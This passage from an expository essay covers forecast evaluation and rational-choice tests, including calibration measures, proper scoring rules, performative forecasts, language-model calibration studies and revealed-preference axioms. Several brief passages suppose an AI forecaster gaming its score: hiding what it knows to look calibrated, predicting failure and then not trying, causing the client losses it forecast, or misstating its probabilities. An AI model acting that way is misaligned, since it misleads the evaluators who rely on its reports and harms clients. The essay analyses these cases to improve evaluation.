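Murphy's split also helps diagnose errors in language models' forecasts. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models about 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The models saw only the question, with no news or search results. On questions that resolved after Claude Opus's training data ended, the model had a calibration error of 0.012, a resolution of 0.034 and an uncertainty of 0.215, which gives a Brier score of 0.193. Perfect calibration would have improved the score only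 to 0.181. The model's main weakness was that its forecasts barely separated events that happened from those that didn't. The four Claude models beat a constant forecast of the base rate by only 0.024 to 0.033. Access to news would probably have raised the resolution, so these figures are a poor guide to what a forecasting system with search can do.

### Calibration without knowledge

Forecaster A is the simplest example of a forecaster who earns a good calibration score without skill, but A still has to know how often it rains. Surprisingly, a forecaster can earn a good calibration score without knowing even that.

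In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates by conditionalization and sees each outcome before making the next forecast must expect to be well calibrated in the long run. He thought this had "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster cannot allow that their model might turn out to be miscalibrated, even though another coherent forecaster with an incompatible view of the weather can be just as certain of being well calibrated. Yet Oakes (1985) showed that any fixed forecasting rule is miscalibrated on some pattern of weather. This happens, for example, if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

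Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) got round this by letting the forecaster randomise. A method Foster published in 1999 shows how this can work. Suppose the forecaster can give the chance of rain only as 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, and records how often it rained after each forecast. If some forecast is close to its record, the forecaster uses it. If not, there must be two neighbouring forecasts, say 35% and 45%, where it has rained too often after the lower one and too seldom after the higher one. (It can't have rained too seldom after the lowest forecast or too often after the highest, so the errors must change direction somewhere in between.) The forecaster picks between these two at random. Rain would improve the record of the 45% forecast, and a dry day would improve that of the 35% forecast. Nature has to choose the weather without knowing which forecast will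 be picked, so it can't keep making both records worse.

This procedure uses no information about the weather except past frequencies, and it is calibrated against any sequence of outcomes, even one that an opponent designs. But its forecasts aren't much use for planning. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (2023) reports a trial on hourly rain records from Pittsburgh in which, after about 2,000 forecasts, the method gave a 35% chance of rain every time.

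A forecaster can also improve its calibration by hiding what it knows. Suppose a forecaster has given a 50% chance of rain on ten days, and it rained on four of them. The forecaster is then certain that it will rain on each of the next two days. If it still says 50% on both, six of the twelve days will have been rainy, and its 50% forecasts will be perfectly calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) uses this kind of strategy to show that a strategic forecaster can reach an ECE of zero when an honest one would not. Under the Brier score, the forecaster would receive a penalty of 0.25 on each of the two days, while an honest forecast of 100% would receive none.

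A better measure of calibration can remove the temptation to misreport if all the forecasts are made before any outcome is known. Hartline and colleagues split the forecasts into two groups at a random cut-off, add up the differences between forecasts and outcomes in each group, square the two totals, and average over all possible cut-offs. An honest forecaster has the lowest expected error on this measure. When forecasts and outcomes alternate, as they do with daily weather, *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* proves that no exactly truthful measure can meet the basic requirement that the error vanish for calibrated forecasters but not for miscalibrated ones. Even a truthful measure of calibration doesn't measure resolution, so with enough days A's error would shrink to zero on Hartline and colleagues' measure too.

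### Why incoherent forecasts are always beatable

Proper scoring rules also provide an argument for coherence that involves no betting. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. Compare this with 50% for each, adding the Brier penalties for the two forecasts:

| | 60% and 60% | 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| It stays dry | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

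The coherent pair does better whatever happens, so the incoherent pair is dominated in the same sense as a bad lottery.

A graph shows why, with the forecast for rain on one axis and the forecast for no rain on the other. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts lie on the straight line between them. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). Moving there brings the forecast closer to both ends of the line, so the penalty is lower whether or not it rains.

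Bruno de Finetti proved the general result for the Brier score, and the philosopher James Joyce used it in 1998 to argue that incoherent beliefs are irrational because they are needlessly inaccurate. Predd and colleagues extended the theorem to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule whose penalties add up across events. Under any such rule, each incoherent forecast has a coherent rival with a lower total penalty in every possible outcome, and no other forecast does at least as well as a coherent one in every outcome. The proof uses the same geometric argument, with a different measure of distance for each scoring rule.

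Later proofs dropped the requirement that penalties be additive, and Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, worked out how much continuity the theorem needs. He also constructed a discontinuous, strictly proper rule for which the theorem can fail. This limits the argument for coherence, but only slightly in practice, because the Brier and logarithmic scores are both continuous.

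Different scoring rules can lead to different corrections of an incoherent forecast. If a forecaster gives an event 90% and its negation 30%, the nearest coherent pair is 80% and 20% under the Brier score but about 82% and 18% under the logarithmic score. Under its own scoring rule, each corrected pair scores better than the original whether or not the event occurs.

A coherent forecast that is certain to get a lower penalty than an incoherent one need not be the best forecast. Suppose the forecaster's 60% for rain is right and its 60% for no rain is wrong. Changing the second number to 40% gives an expected total penalty of 0.48, against 0.50 for saying 50% twice. But 60% and 40% doesn't dominate the original pair, because its penalty on a dry day is 0.72 and the original's is 0.52. The theorem guarantees a small improvement even to a forecaster who doesn't know which number is wrong, but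 finding the larger expected improvement takes evidence about rain.

### Outcomes and the choice of questions

Unlike a search for Dutch books, calibration tests and scoring rules need outcomes, and many of them. If a calibrated forecaster says 90% on 20 occasions, it will be right 18 times on average, but 16 or 20 would be unremarkable. For language models, the outcomes must also be absent from the training data, since a model trained on an election result can reproduce it without forecasting. Nel used only questions that closed after the training cutoffs of all five of his models.

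Researchers can test calibration without waiting for outcomes by asking about quantities whose probabilities are already known. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. They also asked how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and computed the correct probability from American life tables.

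The choice of questions can change whether a forecaster appears calibrated. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of its answers to 100 questions and gets 70 right. A researcher who wants a harder test keeps only the 40 questions that a similar model got wrong. If those include 25 of the first model's 30 mistakes, the first model is right on 15 of the 40, or 38%, and looks badly overconfident, even though its answers and confidence are the same.

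Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable. If the events in a set happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% scores 0.0475, which would be a superb score on questions where the events happen half the time. An evaluator should always report the score from forecasting the base rate on the same questions.

The questions should also be reasonably independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, point out that a coherent forecaster that gets no feedback between forecasts should expect to be calibrated on a set of similar events only if it regards the events as independent. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails. Before the first toss, 50% is the sensible forecast for every toss, but the forecaster knows that heads will come up either always or never, so it expects to be miscalibrated. A model that answers each question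 in a fresh session also gets no feedback. If the bank's evaluator asks it about the share prices of 50 companies and a recession then hits all of them, one understandable mistake may make the model look terribly calibrated.

### When a forecast changes the event

The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the event's probability, p, does not depend on the forecast. That assumption is safe for rain, but a published forecast of a run on an investment fund might itself frighten clients into withdrawing their money.

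Suppose the chance of a run is 20% if the agent publishes a forecast of 0%, and rises steadily to 80% if it publishes 100%. In symbols, a forecast of x produces a run with probability 0.2 + 0.6x. The only forecast that matches the probability it brings about is 50%. The expected Brier scores are:

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
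| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The agent's expected score for publishing a forecast x is 0.2 + 0.2x − 0.2x², where lower is better. This is highest at x = 0.5, so the accurate forecast has the worst expected score of any the agent could publish. An extreme forecast makes the event more predictable, and this outweighs the error in the forecast. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, but that no longer guarantees honesty. The agent also expects the same score from 0% and 100%, though its clients would care a great deal which one it chose.

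If clients always panic at a forecast of 100% and never at 0%, both forecasts come true and get a perfect score, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the calm outcome. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is 50% or more, and fill it whenever the forecast is lower, every forecast is wrong. The drivers defeat the forecaster as the hostile Nature does in Oakes's argument, although they are only acting sensibly. When people's response varies continuously with the forecast, at least one accurate forecast always exists, but an agent that minimises its expected penalty may have no reason to choose it.

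The forecaster may also influence the outcome. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry and then try to resolve them. A model trying only to improve its Brier score could have predicted failure every time and then made no effort. The results show no sign of this, since the model predicted far more successes than it achieved. But an agent that forecasts a client's losses and also trades the client's money could improve its score by causing the losses it predicted.

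The safest test uses events that the agent can't affect. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), a study of scoring rules as training rewards, used events that had already happened. The model received only news from before a cutoff date, and a separate system that had no access to the forecast determined the outcome from later news. For future events, the evaluator can keep the forecasts secret until the outcome is known. Neither precaution shows how the agent will behave once people act on what it says.

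### How well calibrated are language models?

In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that modern neural networks were overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeded their accuracy. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues found that larger language models were better calibrated on factual questions, which raised hopes that overconfidence would fade as models grew.

Language models' miscalibration has decreased on some tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy on 15 text-labelling tasks, using 15 bins. The median expected calibration error was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5. The other 16 general-purpose language models all had errors above 0.157. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that had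 to find evidence before answering. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.

How overconfident a model is depends at least as much on the difficulty of the questions as on the model. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. But the models were overconfident on hard tests and mostly underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In the life-expectancy task, they put their chance of being within one year of the right age at 34% on average, when the true figure was under 10%. One explanation is that confidence responds too little to difficulty. A model that is always 80% confident will be overconfident on tests where it gets 60% right and underconfident on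 tests where it gets 95% right.

Nel concluded that reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning had an ECE of 0.395 on KalshiBench. That figure is probably an artefact. The prompt asked for the probability of yes, but GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once in 300 questions, although it must often have answered no to reach its accuracy of 65%. It seems to have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. The calibration table counts how often the outcome was yes, so a confident and correct "no" counts as a large error. Nel also counted wrong answers separately, which avoids this problem. When the five models were more than 90% confident, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time, and GPT-5.2, at 28%, was not the worst.

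Other evidence suggests that reasoning usually improves calibration. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy task, the average ECE was 0.037 for reasoning models and 0.150 for chat models, even though the two groups' guesses were about equally good. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some nearly impossible to answer, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a particular day. GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort.

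ConfidenceBench treats the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but a model can also lower its score by knowing more answers. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, almost twice that.

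The gap between forecasts and results was largest on Khaitan and colleagues' conjectures. The model itself had chosen problems it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 that were clearly stated and still open, its average forecast was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for choosing between problems. The model resolved four of the 17 to which it gave at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70, though with only nine successes this difference could be partly due to luck.

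A user could correct these forecasts as Foster and Hart describe, by replacing each stated probability with the past success rate at that level. But the correction has to be based on similar questions. GPT-5.6 Sol was overconfident by about 16 percentage points when answering questions from evidence, and the Ultra version was overconfident by 51 points on the conjectures. A bank that adjusted its agent's share price forecasts using results from a general knowledge test could easily leave most of the error.

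## Testing beliefs and preferences together

An agent can state coherent probabilities and rank outcomes transitively, yet ignore those probabilities when it chooses. Suppose the bank's AI agent gives a recession next year a 30% chance and no recession a 70% chance, and prefers more money to less. It spends $100 of a client's money on two types of security that cost 50 cents each. The first type pays $1 if there is a recession, and the second pays $1 if there isn't. The agent buys 160 of the first type and 40 of the second.

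No Dutch book works against the agent's probabilities, its ranking of outcomes is transitive, and a single purchase can't violate GARP. But by its own probabilities, the agent bought a dominated portfolio, because 40 recession securities and 160 of the others would have cost the same and given the client a 70% chance of $160 instead of a 30% chance.

The standard account of how beliefs and preferences should combine is *subjective expected utility*, which Leonard Savage axiomatised in 1954. The agent assigns one probability to each state, has one utility function over money, and maximises expected utility. An evaluator can test whether an agent does this from its purchases alone, without asking for probabilities.

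### What two portfolios reveal

In this example, an agent spends points on dollars that it will receive only if a particular state occurs:

| | Cost of $1 in state 1 | Cost of $1 in state 2 | Buys for state 1 | Buys for state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase 1 | 2 points | 1 point | $4 | $3 |
| Purchase 2 | 1 point | 1 point | $6 | $7 |

The agent's purchases satisfy GARP because they reveal a preference in only one direction. The agent spent 11 points on purchase 1, when the second portfolio would have cost 19, so that purchase did not reveal a preference for the first portfolio over the second.

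Now assume the agent's utility function is concave, so that an extra cent is worth no more to it when it has more money. In purchase 1, it could have given up one cent in state 1 for two cents in state 2, where it was poorer. It didn't, so it must think state 1 at least twice as likely as state 2. In purchase 2, it could have moved a cent from state 2 to state 1, where it was now poorer. It didn't, so it must think state 1 no more likely than state 2. No single belief satisfies both conditions.

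A taste for risk can't explain these purchases either. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) describes a condition due to Larry Epstein that doesn't assume concavity. In purchase 1, swapping the two payoffs would have saved a point, so the agent must think state 1 more likely. In purchase 2, swapping them would have cost nothing, so an agent that thought state 1 more likely would have taken the $7 in state 1.

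### Echenique and Saito's axiom

Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found an axiom that captures everything subjective expected utility with a concave utility function implies about such purchases. Make a list of pairs of payoffs from the agent's purchases, with the larger payoff first in each pair. The list is balanced if each state appears first as often as it appears second, and each purchase does too. For each pair, divide the price of the first payoff by the price of the second. The axiom requires that for every balanced list, these ratios multiply to at most 1. In symbols, if pair i contains payoffs aᵢ and bᵢ, with amounts x and prices p per dollar, then for every balanced list

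x(aᵢ) > x(bᵢ) for all i implies p(a₁)/p(b₁) × … × p(aₙ)/p(bₙ) ≤ 1.

In the example, the list pairs $4 with $3 from purchase 1, and $7 with $6 from purchase 2. Each state comes first in one pair and second in the other, and each purchase comes first once and second once. The ratios are 2/1 and 1/1, so their product is 2 and the agent violates the axiom.

To see why the axiom must hold, consider an agent that buys some dollars in every state. It keeps buying until the last dollar is just worth its price:

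μ(s) × u′(x) = λ × p

Here μ(s) is the probability of state s, u′(x) is the value of an extra dollar on top of x, and λ is the value of an extra point in that purchase. In a balanced list, every μ and every λ appears as often in the numerators as in the denominators, so they cancel. The product of the price ratios then equals the product of the ratios u′(aᵢ)/u′(bᵢ). None of the ratios u′(aᵢ)/u′(bᵢ) exceeds 1, because aᵢ is the larger payoff.

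Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, that if purchases satisfy the axiom, some belief and some concave utility function fit them all. A computer can check whether such a pair exists with a linear program, because taking logarithms makes the equation above linear.

Some violations have nothing to do with beliefs. Echenique and Saito describe an agent that buys $2 in each state when dollars in state 2 cost twice as much as dollars in state 1, then buys $8 in state 1 and nothing in state 2 when both cost the same. A 50% belief fits these purchases, but no concave utility function allows the agent to buy less in state 2 after its budget has grown and the price there has halved.

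### How large is the violation?

To measure violations, Andrews proposes an index, E, that ignores small differences between payoffs. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction e. E is the largest e at which the purchases satisfy the axiom. In the example, the violation disappears once $7 no longer counts as more than $6, so E is 6/7, or about 0.86.

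If the agent had bought $6.49 and $6.51 in purchase 2, E would have been 0.997, because buying $6.50 in each state would have satisfied the axiom. Yet the implied beliefs would conflict as much as before, with the odds on state 1 at least 2 to 1 in one purchase and at most even in the other. An index that Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito published in 2023 measures how far beliefs would have to vary between purchases. Andrews points out that this index depends only on the order of the payoffs, so small changes that preserve the order don't affect it. E is therefore more useful for judging whether a small error caused the failure, and the 2023 index for measuring how unstable the agent's apparent beliefs are.

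### Belief or need?

The conclusion that no single belief fits assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both states. If state 1 is the client losing her job, the agent may buy expensive dollars there because she would need them more. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, and it fits the two purchases easily. It also fits them with many different beliefs:

| Chance of state 1 | Value of an extra dollar in state 1, at $4 | Value of an extra dollar in state 1, at $6 | Value of an extra dollar in state 2 |
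|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the 50% row, a dollar in state 1 is worth twice as much as a dollar in state 2 until the agent has $4 in state 1, and at least as much until it has $6. So the agent buys $4 in state 1 when a dollar there costs twice as much as a dollar in state 2, buys $6 when the prices are equal, and spends the rest on state 2. In the other rows, the changes in the probabilities and the values offset each other exactly, so the agent buys the same portfolios.

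The same problem arises when an agent passes the test. If its purchases fit a 50% chance of job loss and the same utility function in both states, they also fit an 80% chance and a utility function that is a quarter as steep after a job loss. More purchases wouldn't distinguish these cases, because both kinds of agent would make the same choice from every budget. Choices alone therefore can't show what an agent believes. An evaluator can make it more plausible that the utility function is the same in each state by using states that nobody cares about, such as the colour of a ball, but this doesn't show how likely the agent thinks a job loss is.

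### The Allais and Ellsberg choices

Subjective expected utility also requires a condition that many reasonable people reject. *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals* (2013) describes Savage's version, in which an agent's preference between two options that give the same results in some states shouldn't depend on what those results are. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition is the counterpart for lotteries with known probabilities.

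The economist Maurice Allais challenged this idea in 1953. In a version of his problem with 100 numbered tickets, a person chooses between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B and D over C. But A and B are identical on tickets 12–100, and so are C and D. On tickets 1–11, A matches C and B matches D, so an expected-utility maximiser that prefers A to B must prefer C to D.

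The usual defence of the Allais choices is that A offers certainty. Someone who gives up A and draws ticket 1 has thrown away a guaranteed fortune, while someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing D would probably have won nothing anyway. Savage made the Allais choices at first, but after setting out the tickets in this way he changed his mind and regarded his original answer as a mistake.

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, permits both choices. Expected utility multiplies each step up in utility by the chance of getting at least that far, and Quiggin's theory transforms the chance first. Squaring it, for example, makes the agent cautious. If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, then:

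- A is worth 1, and B is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.990.
- C is worth 0.11² = 0.012, and D is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.020.

This agent chooses A and D and never chooses a stochastically dominated lottery. The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a theory of this form as an account of rational choice. She argues that a person may reasonably care about both the spread of a gamble's outcomes and their average utility.

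Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem concerns unknown probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is, which suggests they think red is more likely. But they would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think black is more likely.

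The standard defence is that the evidence doesn't support any particular probability for black, and that avoiding a gamble with unknown odds is sensible caution. This preference for known odds is called *ambiguity aversion*. Under *maxmin expected utility*, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, an agent considers a set of possible probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. If the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, the worst-case chances of winning are:

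| Bet | Worst-case chance |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

The theory therefore predicts both popular choices. Critics reply that a person with no reason to favour black or yellow should treat them as equally likely. Black is then as good a bet as red, and someone who turns down $110 on black for $100 on red is accepting a smaller prize to avoid the risk that black balls are scarce, when they are just as likely to be plentiful.

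Andrews notes that some people may want a system facing real uncertainty to be averse to ambiguity. An evaluator who applies Savage's axioms would fail such a system for its caution. More permissive axioms still rule out some behaviour. Maxmin expected utility with a concave utility function can't explain the two purchases in the worked example. In purchase 1, the agent was poorer in state 2, so its worst-case belief gives state 1 the lowest odds it considers possible, and these must be at least 2 to 1. In purchase 2, it was poorer in state 1, so its worst-case belief gives state 1 the highest odds it considers possible. These must be no better than even, which is a contradiction because the lowest odds can't exceed the highest.

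### How people choose portfolios

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Aluma Dembo, Shachar Kariv, Matthew Polisson and John Quah applied tests of this kind to 154 people, who each divided their money among three states in 50 rounds. The participants knew that state 2 had a 1/3 chance and that states 1 and 3 shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown proportion. They could avoid the ambiguity completely by buying equal amounts for states 1 and 3.

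For each theory, Dembo and her co-authors computed a version of the CCEI, on which 1 is a perfect fit. No one fitted expected utility exactly. The table gives the share of people who scored above three thresholds:

| Theory | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with all three states equally likely | 53.9% | 28.6% | 14.3% |
| Any utility function that respects dominance, with all three states equally likely | 66.2% | 44.8% | 22.1% |
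| Expected utility with adjustable weight on the worse of the two unknown states | 70.8% | 39.6% | 15.6% |
| Any utility function that treats the unknown states alike and respects dominance given the known chances | 83.1% | 68.2% | 38.3% |

Expected utility is a special case of the other theories, so it can't score higher than they do. To check whether the most flexible theory scored higher only because of its flexibility, *Ever since Ellsberg* compared real people with simulated agents that fitted equal probabilities just as well but made random errors. The extra flexibility raised the real people's scores by more, which suggests that some of them were avoiding ambiguity. One participant, who bought almost equal amounts for the two states with unknown probabilities in nearly every round, scored 0.660 on expected utility, 0.852 when the weight was adjustable and 0.928 on the most flexible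 theory.

Ambiguity aversion seems to have been mild for most people, since the best-fitting weight was usually only slightly above the expected-utility value. Expected utility also fitted these people about as well as it fitted 168 others who knew that all three states were equally likely (p = 0.23 for a difference). If ambiguity were a major reason for departing from expected utility, the theory should have fitted worse when the probabilities were unknown. It would also be useful to compute the most flexible score for the group with known probabilities, who had no ambiguity to avoid.

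Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, reached a more negative conclusion about ambiguity. Most participants' choices fit some utility function but not subjective expected utility, and maxmin expected utility explained no more than subjective expected utility did. People bought less of the payoff tied to a state when its price rose, as the theory predicts, but they didn't adjust enough to fit the theory. The results were similar for students and for a general sample of Americans. Although the two studies used different experiments, both found that people's choices fit a stable ranking much better than they fit a single belief combined with a single utility function.

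### Language models and unknown odds

Andrews wrote in August 2026 that no one appeared to have tested whether language models' portfolio choices are consistent with subjective expected utility. The available evidence comes from simpler experiments.

Tak and colleagues found that models comply more with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms when they reason first. They also examined how a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, handles risk. When the probabilities were known, it nearly always chose the option with the higher expected value. It strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with an unknown chance. They describe this preference, called ambiguity aversion, as near-complete in reasoning models.

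These results are compatible, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern lotteries with known probabilities. An agent can satisfy all of them and still prefer known odds to unknown ones. The strength of that preference is also unclear. The gambles had equal expected values if the unknown chance was taken to be 50%, so the model gave up nothing by choosing the known one, and even a tiny preference could decide every choice. Choosing the known gamble doesn't by itself violate expected utility either, since the model might assign the unknown chance a probability below 50%. An evaluator should also offer a bet on the opposite outcome, as Ellsberg did, and vary the prizes to see how much expected value the model will give up for known odds.

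Telling the model to feel sad made it slightly more averse to ambiguity, while adding a signal for sadness to its internal activations made it less averse.

### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

Because choices alone can't reveal beliefs, an evaluator may instead ask the model for a probability and check whether its decisions match. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) did this with four medical problems: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and persistent crying in children. In one session, a model gave the probability that a patient had a condition. In another, it saw the same information and diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

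If a model's stated probability reflects all the model's information about a patient's condition, its decision shouldn't help predict whether the patient has the disease once the probability is known. If a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 45% of those it diagnoses have the disease compared with 20% of those it clears, its decisions contain information that its stated probability leaves out. This test works for any utility function that depends only on the decision and the patient's true condition, and it allows for random variation in decisions.

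All 16 combinations of model and medical problem failed. The size of the failure varied, however. Yamin and colleagues measured how much knowing the decision reduced the squared error in predicting the patient's condition, averaged over the four problems:

| Model | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% |

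For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average reduction was not clearly different from zero. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't remove the failures. Noise may explain some of the missing information. If a model gives a probability of 30% in one session and 40% in the next, its decision can carry information that neither number contains on its own.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. The decisions clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly didn't in one, Llama on fever. Models that did well on these tests didn't necessarily have coherent probabilities, so an evaluator can't substitute one kind of test for the other.

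A model that passes both of Yamin and colleagues' tests may still state probabilities it does not believe. Suppose a model treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, so it diagnoses the disease whenever it believes the probability is above 50%, but it states half the probability it believes. It therefore diagnoses whenever it states more than 25%. A model that believed the stated probabilities, and treated a missed disease as three times as bad as a false alarm, would give the same answers. Comparing the stated probabilities with outcomes could show that they are too low, but not which of the two models produced them.

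## What counts as the same option and the same agent

A consistency test compares an agent's choices on different occasions, so the evaluator must first decide which options are the same on each. Someone who picks coffee over tea at breakfast and tea over coffee at bedtime contradicts herself only if coffee is one option whatever the hour. Each of the tests so far makes a decision of this kind:

| Test | What the evaluator treats as the same |
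|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | Lotteries that give the same chance of each amount |
| Transitivity | An option, whatever the agent could have had instead |
| GARP | A bundle of goods, whatever the prices |
| Dutch books | Sets of tickets that pay the same in every outcome |

The tests could never find a fault without decisions about what counts as the same option and the same agent, though these decisions usually seem too obvious to mention. The agent that bought mostly rice when rice was expensive, and mostly beans when beans were expensive, violated GARP. But if expensive rice and cheap rice are different goods, the agent never faced the same option twice, and its purchases were consistent. Treating them as different goods seems hard to justify for rice, but many people do value a wine or a watch partly for its price.

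### Sen's polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen showed how much depends on the description of the options. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes his example of a dinner guest who takes nothing when the fruit basket holds one apple, because taking the last one would be rude, but takes an apple when the basket holds two. Her first choice implies that she prefers taking nothing to taking an apple, and her second implies the reverse. She has violated the weak axiom, but most people would find her behaviour reasonable.

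In another of his examples, described in Mamou's (2018) *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, your choices form a cycle. A friend offers you two desserts and will eat whichever you leave. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, you take the small one to be polite.

In Sen's third example, a distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. The acquaintance then offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and you stay at home. Adding an option you don't want has reversed your choice between the other two, because you have learned something about your host from the menu.

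One experiment found that language models' preferences between two portfolios shift when a tester adds a third that is worse than both. The shift would be reasonable if the bad portfolio were evidence about the seller of all three. The portfolio probably wasn't such evidence, since the models saw each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation and had little else to learn.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concluded that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the agent's aims, values or norms. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (2012), he answered that it is, but granted that there are still practical reasons for using consistency conditions.

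### Writing the norm into the test

Bossert and Suzumura try to reconcile Sen's examples with revealed preference by adding the norm to the data. They represent the norm as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option the agent may not choose from it. The agent passes if some ranking places the option chosen from each menu at least as high as every other option the norm permits on that menu.

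For the dinner guest, the list has one entry, the norm against taking the only apple in a basket. Her first choice then reveals nothing about how she ranks apples, because the norm had already ruled the apple out. Only her second choice counts, and it is consistent by itself. A guest would still fail the test if she took nothing from a basket of two apples but took an apple from a basket of three, because the norm allows her to take one from either basket.

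The invitation to tea needs a different treatment, which Bossert worked out in an earlier paper. The guest chooses between tea and staying at home, but she cares whether the house she visits is drug-free. Suppose tea in a drug-free house is worth 10 to her, staying at home 5, and tea in a house with cocaine 0. If she thinks 90% of her acquaintances are drug-free, an ordinary invitation is worth 9 and she accepts. Once the host mentions cocaine, the invitation is worth 0 and she stays at home, although her preferences between outcomes haven't changed.

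Both repairs work, but I doubt Sen would have objected to them, because each adds information that the choices don't contain. Bossert and Suzumura call his point "well taken". They place almost no limits on what a norm may forbid, although they don't claim that every norm is desirable. An evaluator who wrote the norm after seeing the choices could therefore forbid everything the agent had turned down, and any record of choices would pass. Their method lets us test an agent whose norms we already know, but it doesn't refute Sen's philosophical claim.

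The bank's AI agent will have norms of this kind too. If a rule bars it from owning more than a tenth of any fund, it may pass over its favourite fund when that fund is small and buy it when it is large. An evaluator who doesn't know the rule will record these choices as contradictory.

### When every difference counts

If being the last one makes an apple a different option, someone defending an agent with cyclic preferences can try to explain away any cycle by redescribing the options in the same way. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). In his example, which Mamou retells, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home.

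Maurice says that his choices aren't circular, because staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. He really has four options, which he ranks like this:

1. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering

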